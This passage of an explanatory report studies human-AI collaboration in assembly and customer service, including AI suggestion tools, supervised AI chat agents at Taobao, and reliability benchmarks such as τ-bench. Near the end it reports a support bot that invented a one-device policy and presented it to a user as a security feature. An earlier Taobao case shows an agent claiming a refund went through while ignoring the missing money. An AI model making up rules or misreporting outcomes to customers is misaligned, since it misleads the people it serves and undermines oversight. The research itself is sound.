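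The 2017 paper also tested whether the robot should take people's preferences into account. Of the 18 participants in that experiment, 14 preferred building to fetching, but people were usually willing to give up their preferred tasks to make the team more efficient. Giving someone favourite tasks could even make the teamwork worse if it meant more idle time. So it makes sense to use preferences to choose between equally fast schedules, and to be more careful about slowing the team down to satisfy them.

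### When a worker should depart from the plan

These results don't show that workers should always follow the algorithm. Participants in the Lego experiment worked from the same list of times as the robot, so they could only repeat the algorithm's calculation, and they did it less well. An experienced operator may have information that the algorithm lacks, such as that a crate has arrived damaged or that a colleague is still learning the job. Gombolay and colleagues cite earlier research in which veteran operators could sometimes quickly produce a plan that outperformed optimisation algorithms.

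Departing from the plan is most likely to help when the worker has information the algorithm lacks, and most likely to hurt when she only believes she can schedule better or takes on extra work out of habit. Managers can tell these cases apart by asking for a reason for each departure, ideally with a single tap on the screen rather than a form. If the same reason keeps coming up, such as a part that often arrives bent, the engineers should add it to the data the algorithm uses.

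Judging the departures by their results is harder. Workers probably depart from the plan more often on difficult jobs, which would have taken longer anyway, so a simple comparison of finishing times makes the departures look worse than they are. In a fairer test, the factory would allow departures on a random selection of orders and not on the rest, with an exception for anything that affects safety. It could then compare all orders in the two groups, whether or not anyone departed from the plan.

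### Four hours with a collaborative robot

The Lego rounds were too short to show how people cope with a robot over a shift. *Manual assembly and Human–Robot Collaboration in repetitive assembly processes* (Gervasi, Capponi and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment at the Politecnico di Torino in which twelve people assembled tile cutters for four hours by hand and four hours with a collaborative robot, in random order. A collaborative robot is designed to share a workspace with people without a fence. Two more participants joined each assembler, one to record mistakes during the work and one to check the finished products. All 36 participants were between 20 and 25 years old, and none had worked with such a robot or assembled a tile cutter before.

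This was static allocation. The robot fetched, held and turned the larger parts, and the person did nearly everything that needed dexterity, such as inserting rods and tightening bolts. In the manual shift, the person did all the same steps in the same order.

The researchers distinguished process defects, which are mistakes during assembly, such as a dropped washer or misplaced part, from product defects, which leave the finished tile cutter faulty. There were significantly fewer process defects with the robot in both halves of the shift. Product defects were also slightly less common, but that difference could be due to chance. The robot saved people from slips they would mostly have corrected themselves, which saves time and annoyance but is not evidence that customers would receive better tile cutters.

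Another problem is that the researchers compared total defects per half-shift, even though the assemblers completed 928 tile cutters by hand and only 705 with the robot. A person who makes 24% fewer products has fewer chances to drop a washer, so total defects could fall even if the defect rate per product stayed the same.

A second paper helps here. Gervasi, Capponi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing psychophysical state and cognitive performance in human-robot collaboration*, followed human mistakes from one tile cutter to the next, in what appear to be the same shifts. They fitted a learning curve, *Y* = *a* × *n*^*b*, where *n* is the number of the attempt, *a* the average number of mistakes on the first attempt and *b* a negative number that describes how quickly mistakes decline. Their fitted values give the following averages per tile cutter:

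| Human mistakes | By hand | With the robot |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds, 1st attempt | 1.14 | 0.94 |
| All kinds, 50th attempt | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Misplaced parts, 1st attempt | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| Misplaced parts, 50th attempt | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The difference between the two curves for total mistakes could be due to chance, but people working with the robot clearly misplaced fewer parts at the start. Participants said that the robot's movements reminded them of the next step, and that because it always held a key component the same way, they could more easily remember where the others went. By the fiftieth tile cutter, people had learned this anyway, and the robot was preventing only about one misplaced part in 25 products. This evidence suggests that the robot is most useful for teaching beginners.

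The effect on speed is less clear. By the first paper's counts, a tile cutter took about 186 seconds to make by hand and 245 with the robot. The second paper calls the production rates comparable and gives a total of 720 tile cutters, based on about 60 per four-hour shift. But twelve people making 60 each would reach 720 in one shift, and everyone worked two, so that total seems to cover only half the work. The first paper's counts are more plausible, since the researchers' estimates for each step total 252 seconds with the robot. The robot's movements take up 50 of those seconds, and the person could do little but wait during many of these movements.

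Waiting may also explain how people felt. In a questionnaire, the assemblers rated the work with the robot as less mentally demanding in both halves of the shift. Wrist sensors showed that skin conductance, which rises with stress, was lower with the robot in the first half, but the difference disappeared in the second. The slower-changing part of the signal, which the researchers interpreted as cognitive load, was lower with the robot in the first half and slightly higher in the second. By the second half, several participants wanted the robot to speed up. Heart-rate measurements in the first paper suggested that people were more relaxed when they worked by hand, but the difference was not significant in the second paper, which adjusted for variation between individuals.

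The first paper compares 27 measures at two points in the shift. Even if the robot had no effect, two or three of these comparisons would, on average, be significant by chance at a 5% threshold. The paper found ten, so the robot very probably had some effect, but a single borderline result, such as less tiredness in the left arm, is weak evidence.

A factory could respond to these findings by changing the allocation as people learn. A new assembler would follow the robot's sequence and pace. After a few dozen products, she could set a faster pace within the safety limits or take over the steps where she mostly waits. The Torino experiment did not test this change, but it would address the participants' complaint.

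Controlled experiments like this are rare even in laboratories. Gervasi and colleagues knew of no earlier one that compared manual and collaborative work on a repetitive assembly process, and neither their participants nor those in the Lego experiments took part as factory workers. Barravecchia and colleagues describe a case from production, in which collaborative robots position parts precisely for aircraft ribs and people make the adjustments. This reduced time, risks and costs. Before relying on a report like this, a factory should check whether a comparable group kept working by hand, because new tools or a new layout introduced with the robot could also explain the gains.

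### How corrections can train a robot

The Torino robot handled the parts the same way for every tile cutter. Most of its failures were emergency stops after it hit an object. The worker can clear the obstruction, but the robot could collide with something again unless an engineer changes the program or the layout.

In the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest in which robots performed tasks in a mock disaster zone, most teams had a supervisor approve a few actions at a time and went back to controlling the robot by hand when its autonomy failed, according to a review cited by Gombolay and colleagues. A robot can also ask for help. Gombolay and colleagues describe a system by Tellex and colleagues (2014) that sends a person a question when it can't resolve a conflict in its plan. The person then doesn't have to watch constantly for problems the robot can detect, but still has to watch for others.

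Corrections can have a lasting effect if the robot runs on a learned policy, a program that turns camera images and joint positions into the next movement and that engineers train on examples. In the housing cell, the process could look like this:

1. An operator steers the arm through the loading task many times. The system records the camera images and her movements, and training adjusts the policy until it makes similar movements in similar situations. This is called imitation learning.
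2. The robot tries the task alone. If loading a blank takes 20 movements and each has a 99% chance of going right, the whole sequence succeeds only 82% of the time. The real figure may be lower, since one slightly wrong movement can lead to a situation that none of the demonstrations included.
3. The operator sees the gripper approach a blank at a bad angle. She takes control, straightens it and hands control back. The recording marks when she started and stopped.
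4. Engineers add her movements to the examples, because they show what to do in exactly the kind of situation that the policy handled badly. They leave out the seconds just before she took over or mark them as a failure. Otherwise the policy would learn to repeat the mistake.
5. They retrain the policy on the old demonstrations and the new corrections together. With the corrections alone, it could get worse at ordinary blanks.
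6. They test the new version without help on blanks that played no part in the training, and install it only if it does better than the old one.

A robot trained by imitation tends to work at roughly the operator's pace. Reinforcement learning can produce a faster robot because it scores results instead of copying movements. A correctly loaded blank might earn one point, reduced by 1% for every time step it took. Success after 100 steps is then worth about 0.37 points and success after 50 steps about 0.61, so training favours faster movements. But an untrained robot almost never succeeds by chance, so it has nothing to learn from. An operator can provide the first successes by stepping in and guiding the arm to the end, and she should have to do this less often as the policy improves.

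Both methods depend on the quality of the corrections. If one operator always steers around a clamp on the left and another on the right, a simple policy may average the two and drive straight into the clamp. Operators can avoid this by agreeing on one way to recover. An operator who takes over too late mostly records how to escape from serious trouble. If she takes over at the first wobble, she never finds out whether the robot would have recovered by itself. Such an early takeover resembles a wrongful override, but it also goes into the training data.

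If the gripper scratches the far side of a housing, the operator can't see the damage and won't take over, so the attempt will be recorded as a success. Someone should therefore compare the robot's recorded successes with the inspection station's results before each round of training.

### Measuring the improvement

A higher success rate doesn't prove that the corrections have paid off, because the robot may have become more reliable by slowing down. In this invented example, each takeover adds 60 seconds:

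| | Before retraining | Retrained, same speed | Retrained, slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's cycle time | 40 s | 40 s | 50 s |
| Cycles with a takeover | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| Average time per housing | 46 s | 41.2 s | 50.6 s |
| Operator's time per housing | 6 s | 1.2 s | 0.6 s |

The slower version needs the least help but produces the fewest housings. It could still be the right choice if the operator's time is the bottleneck, since the time she spends on each housing limits how many robots she can help. The calculation should also include the hours she spends on demonstrations and the time engineers spend on retraining.

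The factory can compare the versions fairly by switching between them at random during the same shifts, so that both get the same mix of blanks and lighting. Ideally, the operator doesn't know which version is running, because she may take over sooner from one she distrusts.

The test also has to include enough attempts to detect failure rates that would matter in the factory. A robot that succeeds in all 50 laboratory attempts could still have a true failure rate of almost 6% (at 95% confidence). In a cell that handles 1,000 housings a shift, that would mean nearly 60 failures, or about one every eight minutes of an eight-hour shift.

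## Giving customer service staff AI suggestions

In suggestion mode, a chat worker can correct the AI's mistakes before the customer sees them. Suppose a customer of the online shop writes that she returned a jacket nine days ago and still has no refund. The suggestion tool passes the conversation and the order record to a language model. The model drafts a diagnosis (the seller has the jacket but hasn't released the money) and a next step (press the seller for the refund). The draft appears in a box that only the worker can see, and the worker can send it unchanged with one click.

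Developers usually train such a model further on past customer service chats. If they label each chat with how long it took, whether it solved the problem and whether one of the company's best workers handled it, the model learns to favour the replies typical of quick, successful chats. Beginners may then pick up the habits of experienced staff from the tool.

### Gains at a software company

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023; final version in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025) studied an early AI tool for customer service staff at a company that sells business software to small firms in the United States. Most of the company's 5,172 support workers were in the Philippines. The tool, which ran on a model from OpenAI's GPT family, suggested replies throughout the chat and linked to technical documents. It gave no suggestions on problems for which it had too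 little training data.

Only two people could teach the three-hour introduction to the tool, and the company had paid for a limited number of licences. Workers in the same team therefore started at different times, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. In total, 1,636 workers got the tool. The researchers compared the change in each worker's results after getting it with the change over the same months among workers without it. Managers chose who went first, so this was not a randomised trial. A pilot that gave workers access at random had similar results, but the researchers could identify only the 22 workers who had the tool, not the control group.

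Workers resolved 1.97 issues an hour before they had the AI suggestion tool. With it, they resolved 0.30 more an hour, a gain of 15%. (The 2023 draft by Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gain at 14%.) The average chat had taken 43 minutes and became 3.7 minutes shorter, and workers handled more chats at once. The share of issues resolved and customer satisfaction hardly changed on average.

The tool mainly helped weaker and newer workers. Among workers ranked by a combination of speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction, the lowest fifth resolved 36% more issues an hour with the tool. The highest fifth resolved no more an hour than before, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Workers with two months' experience and the tool did as well as workers with more than six months' experience and no tool.

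The time saved also depended on how common a topic was and how much experience the worker had with it. The tool shortened chats about the most common topics by about 10%, fairly rare ones by 14% and the rarest by 11%. Even novices can handle common tasks such as resetting a password, and the model had little information to draw on for very rare problems. Among equally common topics, the tool saved the most time on those the worker had seldom handled.

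### What happened when the tool went down

A worker who becomes faster with AI suggestions may have learned from them or may only be passing them on. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used outages of the AI system to help tell the difference. In September 2020, for example, an engineer's load test crashed the system, and the share of chats without any suggestion rose from the usual 30–40% to almost 100%.

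When an outage cut off the suggestions, workers who had used the tool for a month were not much faster than before they had it. After three months, they finished chats faster during outages than they had before getting the tool. Workers who had followed many suggestions from the start showed clear gains during outages, while those who had mostly ignored them showed none. The researchers suspect that people learn by trying a suggestion and seeing how the customer reacts.

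This is good evidence that some workers learned to work faster, but not that they learned to solve more problems, because the researchers had data only on how long each chat lasted. Outages were rare, and customers may have brought different problems during them. Workers also chose how closely to follow the tool, so those who followed it most closely may have been faster learners anyway. An outage of a few hours also can't show whether workers' skills fade after years of using the tool.

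### Access and use at Taobao

*Generative AI in Action* reports a four-week experiment in January and February 2024 with 5,940 Taobao workers who had been in the job for less than a year. Alibaba randomly chose 2,895 of them to get a tool that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat.

Workers were free to ignore the AI suggestions. Those with access used one in 21.5% of their chats, sending it unchanged in 17.1% and editing it in 4.4%. Almost 18% of these workers never used a suggestion, and about 6% used one in every chat.

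The effect of offering the tool therefore differs from the effect of using it. Workers with lower ratings used the tool more, so comparing chats with and without a suggestion would be misleading. The researchers instead divided the effect of access on ratings by its effect on use. Access raised ratings by 0.042 points and raised use by 22.8 percentage points on an average day with ratings. By this estimate, a worker who went from never using the tool to using it in every chat would gain 0.042 / 0.228 = 0.184 points.

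| Outcome | Effect of access | Effect of use in every chat |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the issue | −8.2% | −32.3% |
| Chat duration | −1.1% | −4.2% |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | +0.042 | +0.184 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | −1.2 percentage points | −5.4 percentage points |
| Retrials within three days | no clear change | no clear change |

(The percentages are really differences in logarithms. An exact conversion turns 32.3% into about 28% and leaves the small figures almost the same.)

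The division is valid only if access changes nothing for workers who never use the tool. Those workers showed no statistically significant changes. The estimated change in their time to identify the issue was close to zero, which supports the assumption for that outcome. But their ratings rose by 0.039 points, nearly as much as the 0.042 for everyone with access. Although that rise could easily be due to chance, it leaves open whether the better ratings came from using the suggestions. The evidence that the tool speeds up diagnosis is therefore stronger than the evidence that using it improves ratings.

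### Why ratings rose and retrials did not

Ratings may have risen because the chats became easier for customers. Workers who used the suggestions replied faster and wrote a larger share of the messages, even near the end of the chat, when the tool was no longer active. Customers had less to do, sending more short confirmations and fewer pictures. Workers spent as much time typing as before, which suggests they weren't just putting in less effort.

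But the tool didn't change what workers could offer. Alibaba's procedures set out which remedies they may grant, and many need approval from the seller or another system. A quick diagnosis gets the request to the seller sooner, but the seller can still refuse. The experiment was large enough to give a fairly precise estimate of the tool's effect on how often customers came back. Nearly four in ten did, and access to the tool probably changed this retrial rate by less than half a percentage point, if at all.

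### Why the best workers seemed to get worse

The researchers also sorted workers into fifths by their ratings in the four weeks before the experiment. These are the results for those who got the tool:

| Fifth | Chats with a suggestion used | Rating before | Rating during | Estimated effect of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 39.3% | 2.18 | 2.98 | +0.81 |
| Second | 25.3% | 2.88 | 3.15 | +0.19 |
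| Middle | 21.9% | 3.27 | 3.41 | +0.08 |
| Fourth | 18.0% | 3.64 | 3.67 | −0.02 |
| Highest | 18.3% | 4.01 | 3.85 | −0.28 |

Retrials also rose by 0.9 percentage points in the highest fifth and in no other.

*Generative AI in Action* attributes this decline to disrupted attention. When the best workers used the tool, they spent about 24% more time away from each chat answering others, although the evidence for this figure is weak. They also took longer to reply later in the chat, after the tool had helped. More of their customers came back within ten minutes, but hardly more did after that, as one would expect if a worker had left something unfinished. Perhaps a quick start in one chat tempted workers to open the next too soon. The researchers did not assign this switching at random, so they call their evidence suggestive.

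The researchers doubt the obvious alternative explanation, that the best workers relied too heavily on the AI. These workers used fewer suggestions than most others, and the diagnoses they received matched the final issue about as often as anyone else's. However, a worker who seldom uses suggestions can still use the wrong ones. The best workers adopted 19.7% of the suggestions that matched the issue they recorded at the end of the chat, and 15.5% of those that didn't match. They were therefore not selecting suggestions well, even allowing for the crude keyword method used in the comparison. But the lowest fifth of workers selected no better and their ratings didn't fall, so overreliance alone can't explain why only the best workers' ratings did.

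Divided attention is a more plausible explanation at the software company. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think suggestions may distract the best workers or tempt them to accept an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. These workers followed more suggestions over time, even though the quality of their chats had slipped slightly. A company could test the two explanations by limiting a random half of its best workers to one chat at a time. If the tool stopped harming that group's results, divided attention was probably the cause.

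The tool may also have caused less of the decline at Taobao than it seems. Ratings depend partly on luck, and a worker who reaches the top fifth after a lucky month will probably slip in the next one, with or without a tool. Each worker had only around 40 ratings from the earlier period, so luck could easily move a worker's average by 0.3 points. The top fifth's ratings fell by 0.16 points, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that this effect, called regression to the mean, would have lowered them by about 0.15 on its own.

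Comparing the best workers who had the tool with equally rated workers who didn't would solve this problem. But the published estimates adjust only for differences between workers, between days and in a few working conditions, and apparently not for how each fifth of workers would have changed without the tool. The estimates are also hard to believe when scaled up to use in every chat, because two lines of text at the start of a chat would then raise the lowest fifth by 2.14 points to 4.32, well above what the best workers achieved without the tool.

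Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that their results hold when they sort workers by other measures, such as speed, which supports the finding. The problem also affects the slower replies less, since ratings didn't enter into them. The tool may well have disrupted some of the best workers, but a manager shouldn't expect a loss as large as 0.28 points. The researchers checked for regression to the mean in issues resolved per hour and found no strong sign of it. Their check supports the larger gains among weaker workers but doesn't cover the small losses in quality among the best.

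### Which requests benefit

*Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* (Zhang and Narayandas, 2026) describes an experiment in which a company switched on an AI suggestion tool for its chat workers on different dates during 2021. The dates were unrelated to the workers' experience or earlier speed. The 138 workers replied 22% faster with the tool, and their messages showed more empathy and contained more information, according to *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the study.

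Customers who wanted to cancel a subscription ended the chat in a noticeably better mood, because the tool helped workers find out why they wanted to cancel and offer an alternative. They may not have got the cancellation they asked for, however. Customers who complained repeatedly about the same thing, such as late deliveries, got faster replies but were hardly any happier. As at Taobao, the suggestions improved the conversation but gave workers no new way to fix the problem.

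Fast replies could even do harm when a chatbot had already failed the customer. A very fast reply from a person made customers suspect that they were still talking to a machine, and slower replies improved their mood. Zhang and Narayandas suggest both delaying replies and telling customers that a person has taken over. Telling them seems better, since it doesn't make them wait.

### Comparing the studies

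| | Task | Main measures | Period | Who got the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Technical support, about 40 minutes per chat | Issues resolved per hour | 2020–21 | Managers chose, in stages |
| Zhang and Narayandas | Cancellations, complaints and other requests | Reply time, customer's mood | December 2020 to November 2021 | Everyone in the end, on varying dates |
| *Generative AI in Action* | Refunds, returns and similar requests, about 8 minutes per chat | Speed, ratings, three-day retrials | January and February 2024 | A random half of new workers |

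Their main results aren't comparable, because issues resolved per hour rises when a worker handles more chats at once, and chat duration doesn't reflect that. All three tools also predate the current generation of language models. Better models would probably make fewer wrong diagnoses, but they alone would not get sellers to approve refunds or deliveries to arrive on time.

None of the studies had a group of customers whom the AI served alone, so they can show augmentation but not synergy.

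### Choices for a manager

The clearest choice is to give the tool to new and weaker workers first. A company can offer it to a random half of its best workers and compare the two halves, which also avoids the problem with lucky months. Chats handled by the best workers also help train later versions of the tool, so the company loses useful training material if these workers stop thinking up new solutions. One manager told Brynjolfsson and colleagues that some contact centres already have skilled workers review the AI's suggestions and write better ones.

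The effect of an AI tool can also depend on the rest of a worker's job. In a field study at a meal delivery company, Zhang and Narayandas, in *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, found that an AI tool improved the mood of people who worked only in chat but worsened it for those who also worked in other channels. Their explanation is that the tool changed what these workers compared their work with. A manager could respond by keeping people who use the tool on chat for whole shifts.

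A company should measure how long each stage of a chat takes before deciding which stage the tool should help with. At Taobao, identifying the issue took about 36 of the average chat's 466 seconds, so even an instant diagnosis would have shortened the chat by only about 8%. At the software company, diagnosis took up much of the 40-minute chats, so speeding it up could save far more time. An online shop whose workers mostly wait for sellers' approval would gain more from faster approvals than from better drafts.

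Use was voluntary at Taobao and at the software company, so neither study shows what would happen if managers made it compulsory. The estimated effect of use at Taobao applies to workers who chose to use the tool once they had it, and those who refused may have had good reasons. At the software company, workers who were sceptical at first followed more suggestions within a few months without being required to.

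Managers who want to know when workers use AI suggestions should check the logs as well as ask the workers. In a survey five months after the Taobao experiment, two thirds of the workers said they tended to follow suggestions at peak hours or under a heavy workload. In the experiment's logs, however, workers used suggestions slightly less when they had more chats open. Half of the top-ranked workers who left comments in the survey raised concerns about accuracy. Correcting the suggestions that workers reject most often would address those concerns, whereas a usage quota would push workers to send suggestions even when they were wrong.

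## Supervising AI agents that answer customers themselves

A worker who uses AI suggestions decides what the customer reads, but an AI agent that handles a chat on its own sends messages before anyone has checked them. A supervisor can therefore usually step in only after the customer has read a bad message. The outcome then depends on which chats the AI agent gets, how soon someone notices a problem and whether the worker can still fix it.

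### From the first message to the takeover

At Taobao, a simple chatbot answers first and categorizes the customer's problem. If it can't solve the problem, the system labels the chat AI-eligible or AI-ineligible. AI-eligible chats are usually questions about payments.

In the eligible chats that Wang and colleagues describe, the AI agent reads the order and earlier chats to work out what the customer wants, asks for missing details and then follows the same written procedures as the workers. One algorithm scans the chat for wording that signals frustration or doubt, and another checks whether the request has become something the AI agent can't handle. Either algorithm can trigger an escalation. The supervising worker can also follow the chat on a separate screen and take over without an alert.

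In one chat from the paper, a customer had paid 653 for a product and received a refund of only 598. The AI agent apologised, looked up the refund and replied that it had gone through without a problem, which didn't explain the missing money. A worker took over in the fourth round, asked the customer to confirm the order number and found that the refund claim had left out a service fee. She refunded the rest, and the customer thanked her.

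### What the Taobao experiment found

To measure the effect of this arrangement, Alibaba ran an experiment with 647 workers in the second half of August 2024. It randomly chose 302 of them to supervise the AI agent on their eligible chats while they handled all other chats themselves. The other 345 handled every chat without the AI agent. Wang and colleagues compared how each group's results changed from the first two weeks of August, when nobody had the AI agent. Their data cover 680,676 chats.

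| Chats | Share | Duration | Retrials within seven days | Customer rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | −3.1% | no clear change (+0.3 points) | no clear change (+0.055) |
| AI-eligible | 5.8% | −15.5% | no clear change (+2.3 points) | −0.412 |
| AI-ineligible | 94.2% | −1.8% | no clear change (+0.2 points) | +0.091 |

(The paper's figure of 16.8% for the eligible chats is a difference in logarithms, which the table converts exactly.)

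The finding on retrials is weak because the daily data for eligible chats are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of about five percentage points. When the researchers repeated the analysis by the hour, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant. The AI agent may therefore have left a few more customers with an unsolved problem.

Ratings fell sharply on the eligible chats but rose slightly on the ineligible ones, which the AI agent did not handle. The researchers think that workers with fewer chats to write could pay more attention to the rest. These workers switched away from an ineligible chat slightly less often and spent about six seconds less away from it, but that is a small change to explain better ratings, since the average time away was 213 seconds.

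The pay scheme may have contributed. Alibaba multiplied the pay for ineligible chats by a quality bonus but paid for eligible chats by number alone. Workers with an AI agent could leave the eligible chats to it and concentrate on the ineligible ones. Workers in the control group had the same incentive, but they had to write the eligible chats themselves.

The average rating didn't fall because there were about 16 other chats for every eligible one. If the rating changes in both groups stayed the same size, the average would fall once eligible chats made up more than about 18% of the total. They probably wouldn't, since a larger share of eligible chats would also free more of the workers' time. But a firm that expands the AI agent's range can't assume that higher ratings in other chats will continue to offset lower ratings in eligible ones.

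### Where the ratings fell

Wang and colleagues then sorted 11,069 supervised chats by how they ended, and compared each one with a similar chat that a control worker had handled from the start:

| How the chat ended | Share | Duration | Retrials | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation: an algorithm found a request beyond the AI agent's abilities | 44.1% | +21% | no clear change | no clear change (−0.007) |
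| Emotional escalation: an algorithm found frustration or doubt | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Human-initiated escalation: the worker took over before any alert | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.524 |
| No escalation: the AI agent finished the chat | 35.0% | −48% | no clear change | −0.858 |

Almost two thirds of the chats needed a person, and these took longer than if a person had handled them from the start. All the time saved came from the chats that the AI agent finished.

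About two thirds of the loss in ratings came from chats that no human entered. Multiplying each rating effect by its share of chats and adding the results gives an average loss of about 0.45 points, of which these chats account for 0.30. Wang and colleagues don't calculate this sum, but it is close to the 0.412-point loss in the randomised comparison. Emotional escalations lowered ratings the most per chat, but they were so rare that they account for only 0.08 points. Even if workers had fully repaired every one, the average loss would still have been about 0.37 points.

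Better takeovers alone therefore can't solve the problem. In the chats without escalation, the algorithms flagged nothing, the worker saw no reason to step in, and customers came back no more often than usual, but they liked the service less. The researchers suspect that the way the AI agent communicates is the cause. A firm could test that by randomly varying how the AI agent writes and by having someone read the chats that ended without escalation but still got one or two stars.

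The figures in this breakdown are less certain than those from the main experiment because Alibaba randomly assigned workers to the AI agent, but not chats to escalation types. The researchers instead matched chats with similar control chats on twelve variables, including the kind of problem, the tone and urgency of the first message, and the worker's record.

A customer's first message doesn't fully predict how the chat will go. The emotional group consists of customers who became upset later, while the matched chats include many who stayed calm. Some of the upset customers would have been just as upset with a human worker, so −0.928 probably overstates the harm from the AI agent and the late takeover. The bias should run the other way in the chats without escalation. Neither the algorithms nor the worker found a problem in these chats, so they were probably easier than their matches, yet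 their ratings were 0.858 points lower.

The breakdown fits the main result less well for chat duration. The same weighted sum gives a reduction of about 9%, compared with 15.5% in the randomised comparison.

### Why late takeovers fail

Customers had usually been talking to the AI agent for a long time before an emotional escalation. Workers handled 43% of the rounds in these chats, compared with 65% after a technical escalation and 60% when they stepped in without an alert. Since workers wrote a little over five rounds in each case, the AI agent must have handled roughly seven rounds before an emotional escalation and three or four before the others.

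Workers also seem to have made less effort after emotional escalations. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with about 10 after the other types. Wang and colleagues used a language model to rate the transcripts and checked a sample of its ratings against those of two research assistants. The model rated workers as proactive in 44% of the emotional escalations and in 57% or 58% of the others. Workers showed as much empathy as usual, but they asked fewer useful questions and offered weaker solutions.

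The researchers compare this to learned helplessness, in which people give up after learning that effort makes no difference. That is plausible, but a drop of one message is small. An angry customer may also have left sooner or refused to answer questions, leaving the worker with less to write. The experiment can't separate the effect of the customer's behavior from the worker's response to the customer's frustration.

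Technical escalations show that a failed start with an AI agent does no lasting harm if a person takes over early. These customers had to explain themselves twice, first to the AI and then to a person, and their chats took 21% longer, but they rated the service no worse. When workers stepped in on their own initiative, they did so about as early and tried about as hard as in technical escalations. Ratings still fell by 0.524 points, perhaps because some of these customers were already annoyed when the worker noticed. After reading the records, the researchers believe this group includes both technical and emotional problems.

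### Specialist supervisors or mixed roles

All the supervisors in the experiment watched the AI agent's chats while handling about three chats of their own at a time, so they could easily miss the moment when a customer became impatient. Wang and colleagues discuss having some workers only supervise instead. These specialists would probably notice trouble earlier and be more willing to step in. But they would spend their days with customers whom the AI agent had already frustrated, which could exhaust them emotionally. They might also lose touch with ordinary customer problems and eventually lose the skill to solve them.

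Mixed roles keep those skills in use and produced better ratings on ineligible chats. At Taobao's proportions, specialists could recover at most 0.41 points on one chat, while the firm might lose 0.09 points on each of 16 others. Mixed roles therefore seem better when the AI agent handles few chats. Specialists make more sense when it handles many or when a late takeover would do more harm, such as when the AI agent rebooks flights.

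The experiment didn't compare the two arrangements, so a firm that is unsure which to use would have to run its own trial. The trial could include a third group whose workers alternate between supervising for one shift and writing chats for the next few. Nobody in that group would face only angry customers, and supervisors could still give the AI agent's chats their full attention. The firm should also extend the quality bonus to supervised chats.

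### How reliability determines the number of escalations

The number of chats that need a person depends on how often the AI agent fails, which the usual tests of AI agents may not show. In τ-bench, a well-known set of tests, a language model plays a customer with a request, and the AI agent must follow the company's policy and use software tools to look up or change records. It has 115 retail tasks, such as returns, exchanges and changes of address, and 50 airline tasks, according to *CAST* (2026). The AI agent passes if the records end up correct.

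Passing once isn't enough for customer service, because many customers bring the same problem and describe it in different words. *τ-bench* (2024) therefore introduced a measure called pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that an AI agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at a task. If it succeeded in *c* out of *n* attempts, the estimate is the number of ways to pick *k* successes divided by the number of ways to pick any *k* attempts, averaged over all tasks:

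pass^k = average of C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

For a task with nine successes in ten attempts, the estimate for two attempts is 36/45, or 80%.

An AI agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task gets through eight attempts without a failure only 43% of the time (0.9 to the power of 8). But an average of 90% can also come from very different tasks, as this invented example shows:

| | AI agent A | AI agent B |
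|---|---|---|
| Success by type of request | 90% on all ten types | 100% on nine types, 0% on the tenth |
| Average success per attempt | 90% | 90% |
| Success in all eight attempts | 43% | 90% |
| Failures per 1,000 chats | 100 | 100 |

Both fail equally often, but B needs far less supervision. The firm can send the tenth type of request straight to a worker and let B handle the rest. With A, any chat might be one of the 100 that fail, so someone or something has to watch every chat. The success rate per attempt determines how many chats need a person, and pass^k helps show whether the firm can tell in advance which chats those are.

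*Beyond pass@1* (2026) recounts that in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single attempt, but only 25% on all eight of eight attempts. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, the second figure would have been about 2%. GPT-4o was therefore much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

Newer models do much better on single attempts. In August 2026, AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* (2026), a website that collects published scores, listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first with 91.9%. The same model also ranks first, with 99.3%, on LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, which lists scores from a later test with telephone company customers. All 30 of those scores are self-reported, and none has been independently verified.

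The tests also contained mistakes. Some of the airline tasks had answer keys that broke the airline's policy, for instance by cancelling flights that could not be cancelled. Princeton's *Benchmark*, which ranks AI agents on the airline tasks, leaves these out and uses only 26 of the original 50. Its top agent completed 83.1% of its attempts. *SEATauBench* (2026) uses corrected versions of the retail and airline tasks, and mentions newer additions for banking and spoken conversations.

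The most useful scores from 2026 for judging repeated attempts come from a different test. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave AI models 507 business tasks and 20 attempts at each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.31% of single attempts and solved 46.89% of the tasks in all 20 attempts, a measure called pass^20. The older GPT-5.2 succeeded in 46.28% of single attempts, but its pass^20 was only 11.75%. Most of Astra's successes therefore came from tasks it could do almost every time, while most of GPT-5.2's came from tasks it sometimes failed. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once, but its pass^20 was only 17.60%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.53%.

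These were not customer chats, so the scores can't predict how many escalations a particular shop will have. To find out more, the shop can take a few real requests of each type, word each one in at least eight ways, and run them all through the AI agent with a copy of the shop's database. The AI agent can handle the types that pass every time with light monitoring. The types that usually fail should go directly to workers, and those in between need the closest supervision.

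### Failures that set off no alarm

Monitoring for frustration and changed requests misses some of the most expensive failures. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool, found that it logged them out when they switched between computers. When one of them wrote to customer support, an AI system called "Sam" made up a rule and emailed back that Cursor worked with one device per subscription as "a core security feature", eWeek reported.

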